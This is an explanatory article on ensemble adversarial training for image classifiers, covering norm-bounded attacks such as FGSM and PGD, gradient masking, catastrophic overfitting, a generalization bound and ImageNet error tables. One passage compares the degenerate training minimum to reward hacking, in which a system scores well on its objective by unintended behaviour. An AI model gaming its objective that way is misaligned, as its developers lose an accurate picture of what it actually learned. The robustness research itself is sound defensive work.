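# Ensemble Adversarial Training and Attacks Outside the Norm Ball

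## Adversarial examples, norm balls and what lies outside them

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is a picture altered so that the classifier mislabels it, though a person would still label it correctly. A common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates altered pictures during training and trains the network on them with their correct labels. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) proposed a version in which some of those pictures come from attacks on other networks that have already been trained.

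The attacks in "Ensemble Adversarial Training" could change each pixel value by no more than a small, fixed amount. Rotating a photograph, tinting it or having a generative model redraw it can exceed that limit, so a network that resists small pixel changes won't necessarily resist a rotation.

### The norm ball

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, require an adversarial example to look like the original image but get a different label from the classifier. Running the network shows whether the label changed. No precise test exists for whether two images look alike, because it would need a formula for human perception, so most researchers measure a distance between pixel values instead.

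Two distances are common, and *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 classifiers, uses both. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance: square every change, add up the squares and take the root. Once a researcher has picked a norm and a budget, epsilon, the norm ball around an image x is the set of all images x' within that budget:

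$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$$

Tramèr and colleagues use the L-infinity norm. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they set epsilon to 16/256, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. On a scale of 0 to 255 this is about 16 levels of brightness, so a pixel of value 100 can end up anywhere between 84 and 116, and all the other pixels can change by the same amount at the same time. A colour image 299 pixels square holds 268,203 values (three per pixel). Shifting all of them by 16 levels gives the same L-infinity distance as shifting one, but the L2 distance, on the 0 to 1 scale, rises from about 0.06 to about 32.

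Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offer an explanation of why so small a change can flip a label. They start with a unit that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by epsilon, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by epsilon × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. Epsilon stays fixed as images get larger, while n grows with the number of pixels, so many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same to happen in them, and the speed of the attack they built on this idea supports it.

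### Harmless changes that leave the ball

Suppose the left half of a picture is black and the right half is white. If we slide the picture one pixel to the right and fill the gap on the left with black, hardly anyone would notice. Yet a column of pixels along the old edge has gone from 255 to 0, the full range, which is 16 times a budget of 16/256. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so it doesn't matter that the rest of the picture is untouched.

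In the L2 norm, the shifted picture is slightly closer to the original than the noisy one, the reverse of the L-infinity ranking. At 299 pixels square, the shift changes 897 values by the full range, an L2 distance of about 30. Noise of 16 levels on every value gives an L2 distance of 32, yet the noisy picture lies inside the L-infinity ball. Changing the norm does not solve the problem, though, because real images have more edges, so a shift changes more values. Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, plotted both distances for a handwritten digit as it moved across its frame. Neither stayed nearly flat and close to zero for small shifts, as a useful measure of similarity would.

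A norm ball can also contain changes that people plainly see, such as noise on a smooth, clean surface, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds the case of an attacker who erases a few important edges while keeping the perturbation's norm small. Engstrom and colleagues grant that images look alike when they are close enough in some norm, but this holds only for a small enough epsilon.

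Raising epsilon enough to include the shifted picture can also admit pictures of other things. At an L-infinity budget of 1, the ball contains every possible image. There is also a practical obstacle. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) explains that an attack that searches by adding small amounts to pixels is unlikely to find the particular combination that amounts to a small rotation, even when the ball contains it. The attacker has to search over rotations to find the ones that fool the model.

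The norm ball is still useful because it is easy to state and check. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defences, treats resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, which seems right. Tramèr and colleagues also write that L-infinity robustness is not an end goal, and they leave other measures of change to future work.

### Two attacks and a training objective

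The attacks inside the ball rest on the loss, a number that is high when the network's output is far from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses only the sign of that gradient:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

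Here θ is the network's parameters and y is the correct label. FGSM changes every pixel value at once, by the full budget, in the direction that the gradient indicates will increase the loss. This takes one gradient computation, so FGSM is called a single-step attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM's merit is speed and that it often misses the most damaging image in the ball.

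Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the main iterative attack. It takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Π is a projection that returns the image to the norm ball whenever a step takes it outside. Suppose α is 4 levels and the pixel of value 100 increases at every step. After four steps its value is 116. A fifth step would raise it to 120, and the projection returns it to 116. Other pixels may change direction because the gradient differs from step to step, which lets PGD find images that one long step would miss.

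Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

S is the set of changes that the attacker may make, for instance all δ whose L-infinity norm is at most epsilon. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed change with the highest loss. In the outer minimization, the developer looks for parameters that keep this loss low, averaged over the data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training uses an attack to approximate the solution. FGSM gives a rough approximation with little compute, and PGD gives a better one with more. Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its perturbations from attacks on other networks.

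Even adversarial training with FGSM, which takes little compute, can substantially reduce errors on adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, giving equal weight to clean and FGSM images. Its error rate on FGSM images was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training.

A low value of the objective guarantees that no change in S will fool the network, at least on the training data and if the inner maximum is correct. This guarantee does not cover changes outside S, such as the one-pixel shift. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this when they choose the L-infinity ball for S and name richer notions of similarity as a direction for future research.

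### What the attacker knows

Both formulas require the gradient of the target network, which only someone with the network's parameters can compute directly. An attack with that access is a white-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues also give the white-box attacker the architecture, the training procedure, the training data and even the random numbers used in training.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute network, computes adversarial images on it without querying the target, and then applies them to the target. This works because images that fool one network often fool others. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target and adjusts them based on its outputs. If the target returns a score for each class, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the search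 is harder but still possible. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls these variants score-based and decision-based.

The term "black-box" is ambiguous here. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, reserve it for an attacker who can observe the target's outputs, whereas the black-box results of Tramèr and colleagues come from transfer attacks. The terms "transfer attack" and "query attack" are clearer, since a defence may do well against transfer attacks but badly against query attacks.

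A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, and more, so a network should do worse against white-box attacks. This held for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, was 46% against the strongest white-box attacks they tried and 64% against transfer attacks. But the FGSM-trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues did slightly worse against transfer attacks, with an error rate of 19.6% on images transferred from the undefended network and 17.9% on FGSM images computed on itself. Tramèr and colleagues cite this as an early hint that adversarially trained networks can remain vulnerable to transfer attacks.

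### Three meanings of "ensemble"

In ensemble adversarial training, the ensemble is a set of fixed, pre-trained networks that supply perturbations for training another network. After training, that network classifies images without the ensemble.

In machine learning, an ensemble is more often several networks that vote on each image at test time. Engstrom and colleagues test a related method in which a single network labels several randomly shifted and rotated copies of an image, and the most frequent label becomes the prediction. This changes only the prediction step, so a developer could add it to a network trained in any way.

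Ensemble adversarial training uses several source networks to vary the perturbations, but each perturbation is still a small pixel change within the same epsilon. "Ensemble" can also refer to training on several kinds of attack, such as pixel noise together with rotations, and reading the name that way makes the method sound broader than it is. Mądry and colleagues mention training against multiple adversaries as a fuller approximation of the inner maximum.

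Attackers also use ensembles. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) notes that transfer attacks computed on several substitute models at once can reach success rates of up to 100% in certain scenarios.

### Kinds of attack outside the ball

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes semantic attacks in general terms. These attacks change a meaningful property of the picture. The attacker has a function that takes an image and a set of parameters and returns a new image, and searches for parameter values that fool the classifier. Some parameters have a plain meaning, such as an angle of rotation, and others are learned, such as the internal code of a generative model. The size of the attack is the size of the parameters, however much the pixels change. A rotation has one parameter and a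 shift has two, while the ordinary norm ball is the special case with one parameter for each pixel value, or 268,203 for the photograph above.

The table sorts the attacks by what the attacker changes. Its last row is there for contrast, since that attack stays inside the ball.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker changes | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Where pixels sit: rotation, shift, smooth warping | Angle, distance or smoothness of the warp |
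| Colour | Hue, saturation, lighting | Range of the colour parameters |
| Style-space | Statistics of a network's internal activations, which a decoder turns back into a picture | Range of those statistics |
| Generative | The code from which a generative model produces a picture | Distance between codes, or a check by people |
| Feature-objective | Pixel values, chosen for their effect on internal activations | Epsilon, as for FGSM and PGD |

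The categories overlap somewhat. Brightening a whole picture by 10 levels is a change of lighting that stays inside a ball of 16 levels, while brightening it by 30 goes outside. An attack belongs in one of the upper four rows if no pixel budget limits it.

The last row matters because authors use "feature-level" for two kinds of attack. Activations, or features, are the numbers that a network's intermediate layers compute. A feature-objective attack looks for the perturbation that disturbs them most, then clips it to epsilon like any other norm-bounded attack. If it beats a defence, the defence has failed at the task it was trained for. A style-space attack edits the activations directly, for example by changing a channel's average and spread. A decoder then turns the result into a picture whose pixels may differ from the original by any amount, so only this kind of attack provides evidence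 about what happens outside the ball.

Outside the norm ball, the correct label may also change. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, so a network that classifies it as a 9 is correct. Anyone running such an attack must show that the original label still applies, either by tightly limiting the attack's parameters or by asking people.

### Error rate, accuracy and attack success rate

Studies measure the outcome of an attack differently. Tramèr and colleagues report error rates, the share of all attacked images that the target misclassifies. Accuracy under attack is 100% minus the error rate. The denominator of the attack success rate varies between studies. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) divides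 by the whole dataset, so the success rate of an untargeted attack (one that accepts any wrong label) equals the error rate.

Suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 200 of those 800, while the 200 it already got wrong stay wrong. Its accuracy under attack is 60% and its error rate is 40%. The attack success rate is 25% if it counts only the 800 images that were originally correct, and 40% if it counts every misclassified image out of the full 1,000. The second measure would give 20% even for an attack that did nothing, because it includes the network's original errors.

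When the count covers only images that were right to begin with, and the others stay wrong, the figures convert:

$$\text{success rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

The conversion needs the clean accuracy, without which a reader cannot tell a fragile network from one that was inaccurate even before the attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) makes the same point about accuracy under attack, which depends on both clean accuracy and robustness. If a study tests only images that the target classifies correctly, the two success rates are equal.

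If an attack outside the norm ball has no other limit, it can always reach a 100% success rate, if necessary by replacing the image with another. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, therefore recommends that studies of unbounded attacks report how much distortion the attack needed instead of its success rate. A success rate for rotations or tints means little unless the reader knows how far the attacker could rotate the image or change its colour.

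## How ensemble adversarial training works and what its theory guarantees

FGSM, a single-step attack, finds a damaging perturbation only if the gradient at the original image accurately predicts how the loss changes further away. Adversarial training with FGSM can therefore reduce the loss on FGSM images either by teaching the network to classify perturbed images correctly or by changing its gradients so that FGSM produces harmless perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues designed ensemble adversarial training to prevent the second outcome.

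### The degenerate minimum

Single-step adversarial training replaces the inner maximum of the min-max objective with the loss on the FGSM image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y)\right]$$

A network with enough capacity can minimize this objective in two very different states. In the state that the developer wants, no image in the norm ball has a high loss:

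$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \approx \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \approx 0$$

In the other state, the FGSM image has a low loss but some other image in the ball has a high one:

$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues call the second state a degenerate minimum. The training loss is low in both states, so a developer who watches only the loss can't tell them apart.

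Suppose an image has a single pixel of value 100, and an attack can change it by at most 16 levels. The loss rises steadily as the pixel brightens to 116, except for a small dip just above 100. Because of the dip, the gradient at 100 points toward darker values, so FGSM darkens the pixel to 84, where the loss is low. A value of 116 would have fooled the network and is also within the budget. This is an example of gradient masking, in which local gradients point the attack in the wrong direction even though adversarial images exist nearby.

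Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective by behaving in ways its designer did not intend.

### Measurements on two ImageNet networks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had earlier trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with a single-step attack, and it resisted such attacks well. Iterative attacks still beat it, but they transferred poorly between networks, so Kurakin and colleagues expected the network to withstand transfer attacks too. Tramèr and colleagues tested this network and an Inception ResNet v2 that they trained in the same way.

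The training attack was a variant of FGSM, the single-step least-likely class method (Step-LL). FGSM moves an image away from its correct label, while Step-LL moves it towards y_LL, the label to which the network gives the lowest score:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\right)$$

To escape misleading gradients close to the image, Tramèr and colleagues put a small random step before the gradient step. The FGSM version, R+FGSM, is

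$$z = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right), \qquad x' = z + (\epsilon - \alpha) \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_z L(\theta, z, y)\right)$$

where N(0, I) is random noise, of which the attack uses only the sign. R+Step-LL changes Step-LL in the same way. If epsilon is 16 levels and α is 8, a pixel of value 100 first goes to 92 or 108 at random. The attack then computes the gradient at the new image and moves every pixel by another 8 levels, so this one ends at 84, 100 or 116. R+Step-LL needs only one gradient computation, like Step-LL.

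The table gives top-1 error rates in percent, with attacks at epsilon 16/256. The attacks use 10,000 random test images, and the clean error rates cover the full test set.

| Images | Inception v3, standard | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception ResNet v2, standard | Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 22.0 | 22.0 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| Step-LL, white-box | 69.6 | 26.6 | 50.7 | 21.4 |
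| Step-LL, strongest transfer | 43.8 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| R+Step-LL, white-box | 80.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 37.5 |
| Two-step iterative, white-box | 86.3 | 58.3 | 69.9 | 41.6 |

White-box Step-LL raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error rate less than five points above its clean error. Perturbations computed on an Inception v4 network raised it to 36.3%, although transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. R+Step-LL, which takes a random step first, raised it to 64.8%. The random step added 38 points to the error from Step-LL alone, compared with about 10 points on the standard network.

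R+Step-LL beat the two-step iterative attack on this network. Both attacks move each pixel by 8 levels and then by another 8, but the first move is random in R+Step-LL and follows the gradient in the iterative attack. Following the network's gradient at the original image was therefore less effective than taking a random first step. Inception ResNet v2 had the same problem to a lesser degree. Transferred perturbations beat white-box Step-LL there too, but the two-step iterative attack remained stronger than R+Step-LL.

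Adversarial training weakened the attack itself. A standard Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the images perturbed using the standard Inception v3, but 31.1% of those perturbed using the adversarially trained one. If the trained network had only memorized the kind of perturbation it saw in training, its perturbations should have fooled other networks as often as before.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the masking more directly by comparing losses. Their approximation ratio compares the loss that Step-LL reached on 1,000 test images with the loss that an iterative attack reached, so 100% would mean that the single step did as well. They write that on the standard Inception v3, Step-LL "gets within 19% of the optimum loss". They must mean that it reached 19% of the optimum, rather than at least 81% as the phrase would ordinarily mean, because they report 7% for the adversarially trained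 network and treat the drop as a decline in quality. The true ratios may be lower still, because the iterative attack can also miss the maximum.

Although even 19% is low, Tramèr and colleagues consider Step-LL a good candidate for training. Changing a label can take much less than the maximum loss, and Step-LL fooled the standard network on most images. The drop in the ratio is more informative than its level, and it also appears in other networks. The ratio fell from 17% to 8% for Inception ResNet v2, and from 17% and 25% to 0% for two convolutional networks on MNIST.

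On Inception v3, the average cosine similarity between single-step and iterative perturbations (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions) fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the gradient no longer pointed towards the damaging perturbations. The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which means the loss surface had become steeper near the images. The weakness of single-step attacks was therefore not due to a flat loss surface, which could have caused it without any masking.

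Tramèr and colleagues then took about 500 correctly classified images and searched for up to 100 perturbations of each that were perpendicular to one another, lined up with the gradient and each fooled the network. At budgets of 10 levels or more, they found none for about 80% of the images on the adversarially trained Inception v3, and 90 or more for most of the others. Finding none is weak evidence of safety, because the search relies on gradients that may be misleading.

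### The training procedure

Ensemble adversarial training changes where the perturbations come from. It works as follows:

1. The developer picks one or more networks that are already trained and freezes their parameters. These are the fixed sources.
2. For each batch of training images, the developer draws one source at random. The pool contains the fixed sources and the network in training.
3. The developer computes Step-LL perturbations on that source and replaces half of the images in the batch with their perturbed versions. The correct labels stay the same.
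4. The network in training updates its parameters on the mixed batch, and the next batch starts again from step 2.

The three released ensemble-trained models differ in which fixed networks were attacked to produce their adversarial training images. Two of the models are Inception v3 networks. The first, ens3, used another Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet v2, and the second, ens4, used those two plus an Inception ResNet v2. The numbers 3 and 4 include the network being trained, so attacks on that network produced a third of the adversarial images for ens3 and a quarter for ens4. The third model, IncRes-v2-ens, is an Inception ResNet v2 that used two fixed networks, an Inception v3 and another Inception ResNet v2.

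In principle, this takes less computation than ordinary single-step adversarial training, which needs an extra pass through the network for every batch to compute the attack. The developer can compute each fixed source's gradients once for the whole training set and store them. With three fixed sources, only one batch in four on average then needs the extra pass. Seven-step PGD needs seven extra passes for each batch.

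However, Tramèr and colleagues kept all the networks in memory instead of storing the gradients. This forced them to use batches of 16 images on each of 50 machines, half the batch size used for the earlier Inception v3. Training also took longer to converge, with ens3 and ens4 needing 280 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 187 for the network of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. They attribute the slower convergence to the smaller batches and the harder adversarial images.

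### Why fixed sources reduce masking

Write δ(θ) for a perturbation computed on the network in training, and δ₀ for one computed on a fixed source. The two kinds of batch then have different losses:

$$L(\theta, x + \delta(\theta), y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad L(\theta, x + \delta_0, y)$$

In the first, the parameters θ affect both the network's output and the perturbation, so a change in θ that weakens the attack lowers the loss as effectively as one that makes the network robust. In the second, δ₀ doesn't depend on θ, so misleading gradients don't lower the loss, which falls only if the network classifies the perturbed image better.

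The approximation ratios fit this explanation. The ratio was 7% for the Inception v3 whose adversarial training images all came from attacks on itself, 13% for ens3, where a third of the images came from such attacks, and 18% for ens4, where a quarter did. The standard network's ratio was 19%. For the Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training raised the ratio from 8% to 14%. The two-step iterative attack was again stronger than R+Step-LL on the ensemble-trained Inception networks, so the gradient at the original image had become useful to an attacker. These are single training runs, and ens4 differs from ens3 in the variety of its sources as well as in the share of attacks on itself. Tramèr and colleagues mainly credit the separation between attack and network, since the additional source barely improved resistance to transferred perturbations.

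The ensemble-trained networks had more useful gradients but were still not robust to attacks that use them. White-box R+Step-LL and iterative attacks produced error rates similar to those on the earlier Inception v3. The min-max objective uses the worst perturbation for the current parameters, whereas a fixed source supplies a perturbation that was bad for a different network. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this is a good approximation because adversarial images transfer, but it is only a partial one. A standard Inception v3 misclassified 69.6% of the Step-LL images computed on itself and 43.8% of those computed on Inception v4. PGD adversarial training recomputes the attack as the network changes, so the next batch can exploit each new weakness, but a fixed source does not adapt to what the network has learned.

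Random input dropout, which deletes some input pixels during training, is another way to limit masking. In one MNIST architecture, the approximation ratio after adversarial training was 8% with input dropout and 1% without it. Tramèr and colleagues did not use it on ImageNet because earlier work had found that it lowers accuracy too much there.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used the term "catastrophic overfitting" for a failure of single-step training in which a network suddenly loses its robustness. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a network they trained on plain FGSM images ended with 85% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD. It had been moderately robust for part of the training, then lost all of that robustness within a couple of epochs. Stopping early, when a quick PGD test detected the collapse, preserved 39% accuracy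 under PGD.

Starting FGSM from a random point in the norm ball avoided the collapse in their setting. With a step of 10/255, the network reached 46% accuracy under PGD attack after 12 minutes of training. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 51% in 69 minutes.

Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random start. They trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM images until it classified more than 90% of them correctly, but its accuracy was only 18% under 20-step PGD. Wong and colleagues repeated this kind of training with ten random seeds and got an average of 35% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the result depended heavily on the seed. Wong and colleagues' own version, which draws the starting point uniformly from the whole ball and takes a full step, averaged 86% with a standard deviation below one point.

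They suggest that R+FGSM fails because it changes each pixel by the full budget or not at all, so the network never trains on the values in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested this idea in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* by changing PGD training so that every pixel always moved by the full budget. Accuracy under attack barely changed (50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training). They think the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average in the L2 norm, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did as well as FGSM with a random start. The random start worked up to a budget of 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy was 0% again.

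Length can't be the whole explanation, though. By Andriushchenko and Flammarion's formula, perturbations are about 0.82 times as long as plain FGSM's in Wong and colleagues' version, and about 0.71 times as long in R+FGSM if the random and gradient steps cancel on half of the pixels. Wong and colleagues' version trained more reliably on MNIST than R+FGSM, despite its longer perturbations. This comparison ignores the clipping of pixel values to the valid range, which matters on MNIST because most pixels are fully black or white.

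Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured what happens to the loss surface. Their gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point η away in the ball:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\right)\right]$$

Gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the ball and close to 0 if the gradients at different points are unrelated. Around epoch 23 of an FGSM training run, PGD accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% and the alignment collapsed. This combination of low FGSM loss and high PGD loss is the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so the failure seems to need less capacity than the original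 argument assumed. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients diverge.

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still calls catastrophic overfitting a central obstacle for fast adversarial training, and *SORA* (2026) groups the many remedies by strategy, such as random noise and adaptive step sizes. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an early sign of the collapse is a few training images whose loss falls when the attack tries to raise it, and that penalizing these images prevents the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the failure to a backdoor, a learned response to a planted pattern, with the perturbation acting as the trigger.

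Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the parameters of an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training perturbation and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.82 to 0.00. After the collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, although ten-step PGD still fooled the network. A short iterative attack can therefore miss the failure.

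Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the parameters, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed parameters. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the way, while robustness fell by about 70% or more. The collapsed parameters did not have a lower training loss. This suggests that the parameters drift into the degenerate state and the training loss does not push them back, which is somewhat different from a network that gains by masking its gradients. The two accounts are compatible if both states have about the same loss. Pan also finds that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction, so there may still be some pull towards masking.

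These experiments all train a network on adversarial images made by attacking the network being trained. The results apply to ensemble adversarial training by inference, because it still gets a third or a quarter of its adversarial images this way. The method therefore weakens the cause of the failure without removing it.

### The generalization bound

Tramèr and colleagues also derive a theoretical guarantee from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one kind of data and applied to another. Here the training data are images attacked through the fixed sources, and the new data are images from an attack the developer has not seen. For simplicity, they leave out clean images and images attacked through the network being trained.

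Let A₁ to A_k be the distributions of images that the k training attacks produce, and A* the distribution from the future attack. H is the set of networks that training could return, for instance all parameter settings of one architecture. For a network h in H, the empirical risk R̂(h, A_train) is its average loss on the N training images, and R(h, A*) is its expected loss on images from the future attack. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, both are error rates. Theorem 5 states that, with probability at least 1 − p,

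$$\sup_{h \in H} \left|\hat{R}(h, A_{\mathrm{train}}) - R(h, A^*)\right| \le \mathrm{disc}_H(A_{\mathrm{train}}, A^*) + 2R_N(H) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right)$$

The left side is the largest gap, over all networks in H, between training error and error under the future attack. On the right, R_N(H) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks in H can fit random noise. It and the last term cover the step from a finite training set to all the images that the training attacks could produce. Both shrink towards zero as N grows. The discrepancy covers the step from the training attacks to the future one, and no amount of training data reduces it:

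$$\mathrm{disc}_H(A_{\mathrm{train}}, A^*) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sup_{h_1, h_2 \in H} \left| P_{A_i}\left[h_1(x) = h_2(x)\right] - P_{A^*}\left[h_1(x) = h_2(x)\right] \right|$$

The discrepancy is an average over the training attacks. Each attack contributes the largest difference, over all pairs of networks in H, between the pair's rate of agreement on that attack's images and its rate of agreement on the future attack's images. The measure comes from *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009).

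Agreement between two networks is related to error because one of the two could be a network that labels every image correctly. Another network's agreement with it is then that other network's accuracy. If H contains such a perfect network, the discrepancy is at least as large as the drop in accuracy of any network in H between the training attacks and the future one.

Theorem 5 holds only if H contains the correct labelling, a condition it does not state. Suppose that H contains just one network, which mislabels some images. The network always agrees with itself, so the discrepancy is zero, and with enough data the theorem would wrongly imply that its error rate is the same under every attack. The theorem comes from *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Zhang and Ye, 2013). That paper's bound uses a different distance, and the step from that distance to the discrepancy requires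 the condition. The paper also adds a term for cases where the same image has different labels in the two kinds of data.

The corresponding bound of Mansour and colleagues, which does not assume a perfect network, adds the error of the best network in H on the new data and the disagreement between that network and the best one for the training data. If the best network in H mislabels 30% of the images from the future attack, the bound includes those 30 percentage points.

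### Attacks that do not resemble the training attacks

As Tramèr and colleagues note, the theorem holds even if the future attack's perturbations leave the norm ball, because epsilon does not appear in the bound. The theorem covers rotations and changes of colour as well as pixel perturbations, but the discrepancy between the training attacks and the future attack is larger for rotations and colour changes, which weakens the bound.

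Consider an invented case in which the future attack rotates images. Two candidate networks agree on 95% of the images from every training attack but on only 50% of the rotated ones. The discrepancy is a maximum over all pairs, so this pair alone makes it at least 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. Now suppose that training returns a network with a 5% error rate on the training attacks. Even with unlimited data, the upper limit on its error under rotation is at least

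$$0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50$$

The theorem therefore cannot guarantee an error rate below 50%, although the network may do much better in practice.

With large networks the discrepancy is probably much higher than 0.45. Suppose that rotation leaves black corners in the picture. An image classifier can easily detect these, so H may contain two networks that give the same label to every image without black corners and different labels to every image with them. They would agree on nearly all training images and on none of the rotated ones. The discrepancy would then be close to 1, and the bound would allow any error rate. The same argument applies inside the norm ball if some network in H can tell one attack's noise from another's.

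The discrepancy can be large even when the future attack ranks networks by robustness in the same order as the training attacks do, although Tramèr and colleagues describe it as small when the two rankings roughly match. If rotation raised the error of every imperfect network by 45 percentage points, the ranking would stay the same, but the discrepancy would be at least 0.45 as long as H contains the correct labelling.

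Attacks outside the ball can also change an image's correct label. If the future attack turns a 6 upside down so that it looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6, the new data's labels conflict with those of the training data. Zhang and colleagues' extra term accounts for such conflicts, but Theorem 5 omits it.

A developer also cannot compute the bound in advance. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls the bound of Zhang and colleagues "quite uninformative in practice" because its distance requires labelled examples of the new data. The discrepancy of Mansour and colleagues can be computed without labels but still requires the images, and none exist for an attack that nobody has invented yet. Once the attack exists, the developer can run it on the trained network and measure the error directly, as researchers have done with rotations.

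## The original experiments and the 2017 competition

The generalization bound gives no useful number for a large network, so the evidence for ensemble adversarial training is experimental. In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues tested their networks with transfer attacks inside the norm ball. Later that year a public competition let other teams attack one of these networks, first without access to its parameters and then with access.

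### Attacks from held-out networks

Tramèr and colleagues computed their ImageNet test attacks on three holdout networks (Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2) that had not been used to generate training perturbations. A good result on perturbations from a network's own training sources might have meant only that the network had adapted to those sources.

The original experiments used five attacks: FGSM, Step-LL, R+Step-LL, I-FGSM and PGD. I-FGSM starts from the original image and repeats small FGSM steps. The version of PGD used here starts from a random point in the ball and uses a different loss, based on the gap between the score of the correct label and the highest other score. The five attacks were run on each of the three holdouts and on all three combined, giving the 20 attacks reported. Each attack altered 10,000 random test images at epsilon 16/256.

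The table gives top-1 error rates in percent. The "worst transfer attack" column shows the highest of the 20 error rates, and the last column shows that rate minus the clean error rate.

| Network | Clean images | Worst transfer attack | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial training | 22.0 | 40.8 | 18.8 |
| ens3 | 23.6 | 34.0 | 10.4 |
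| ens4 | 24.2 | 33.4 | 9.2 |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6 | 44.4 | 24.8 |
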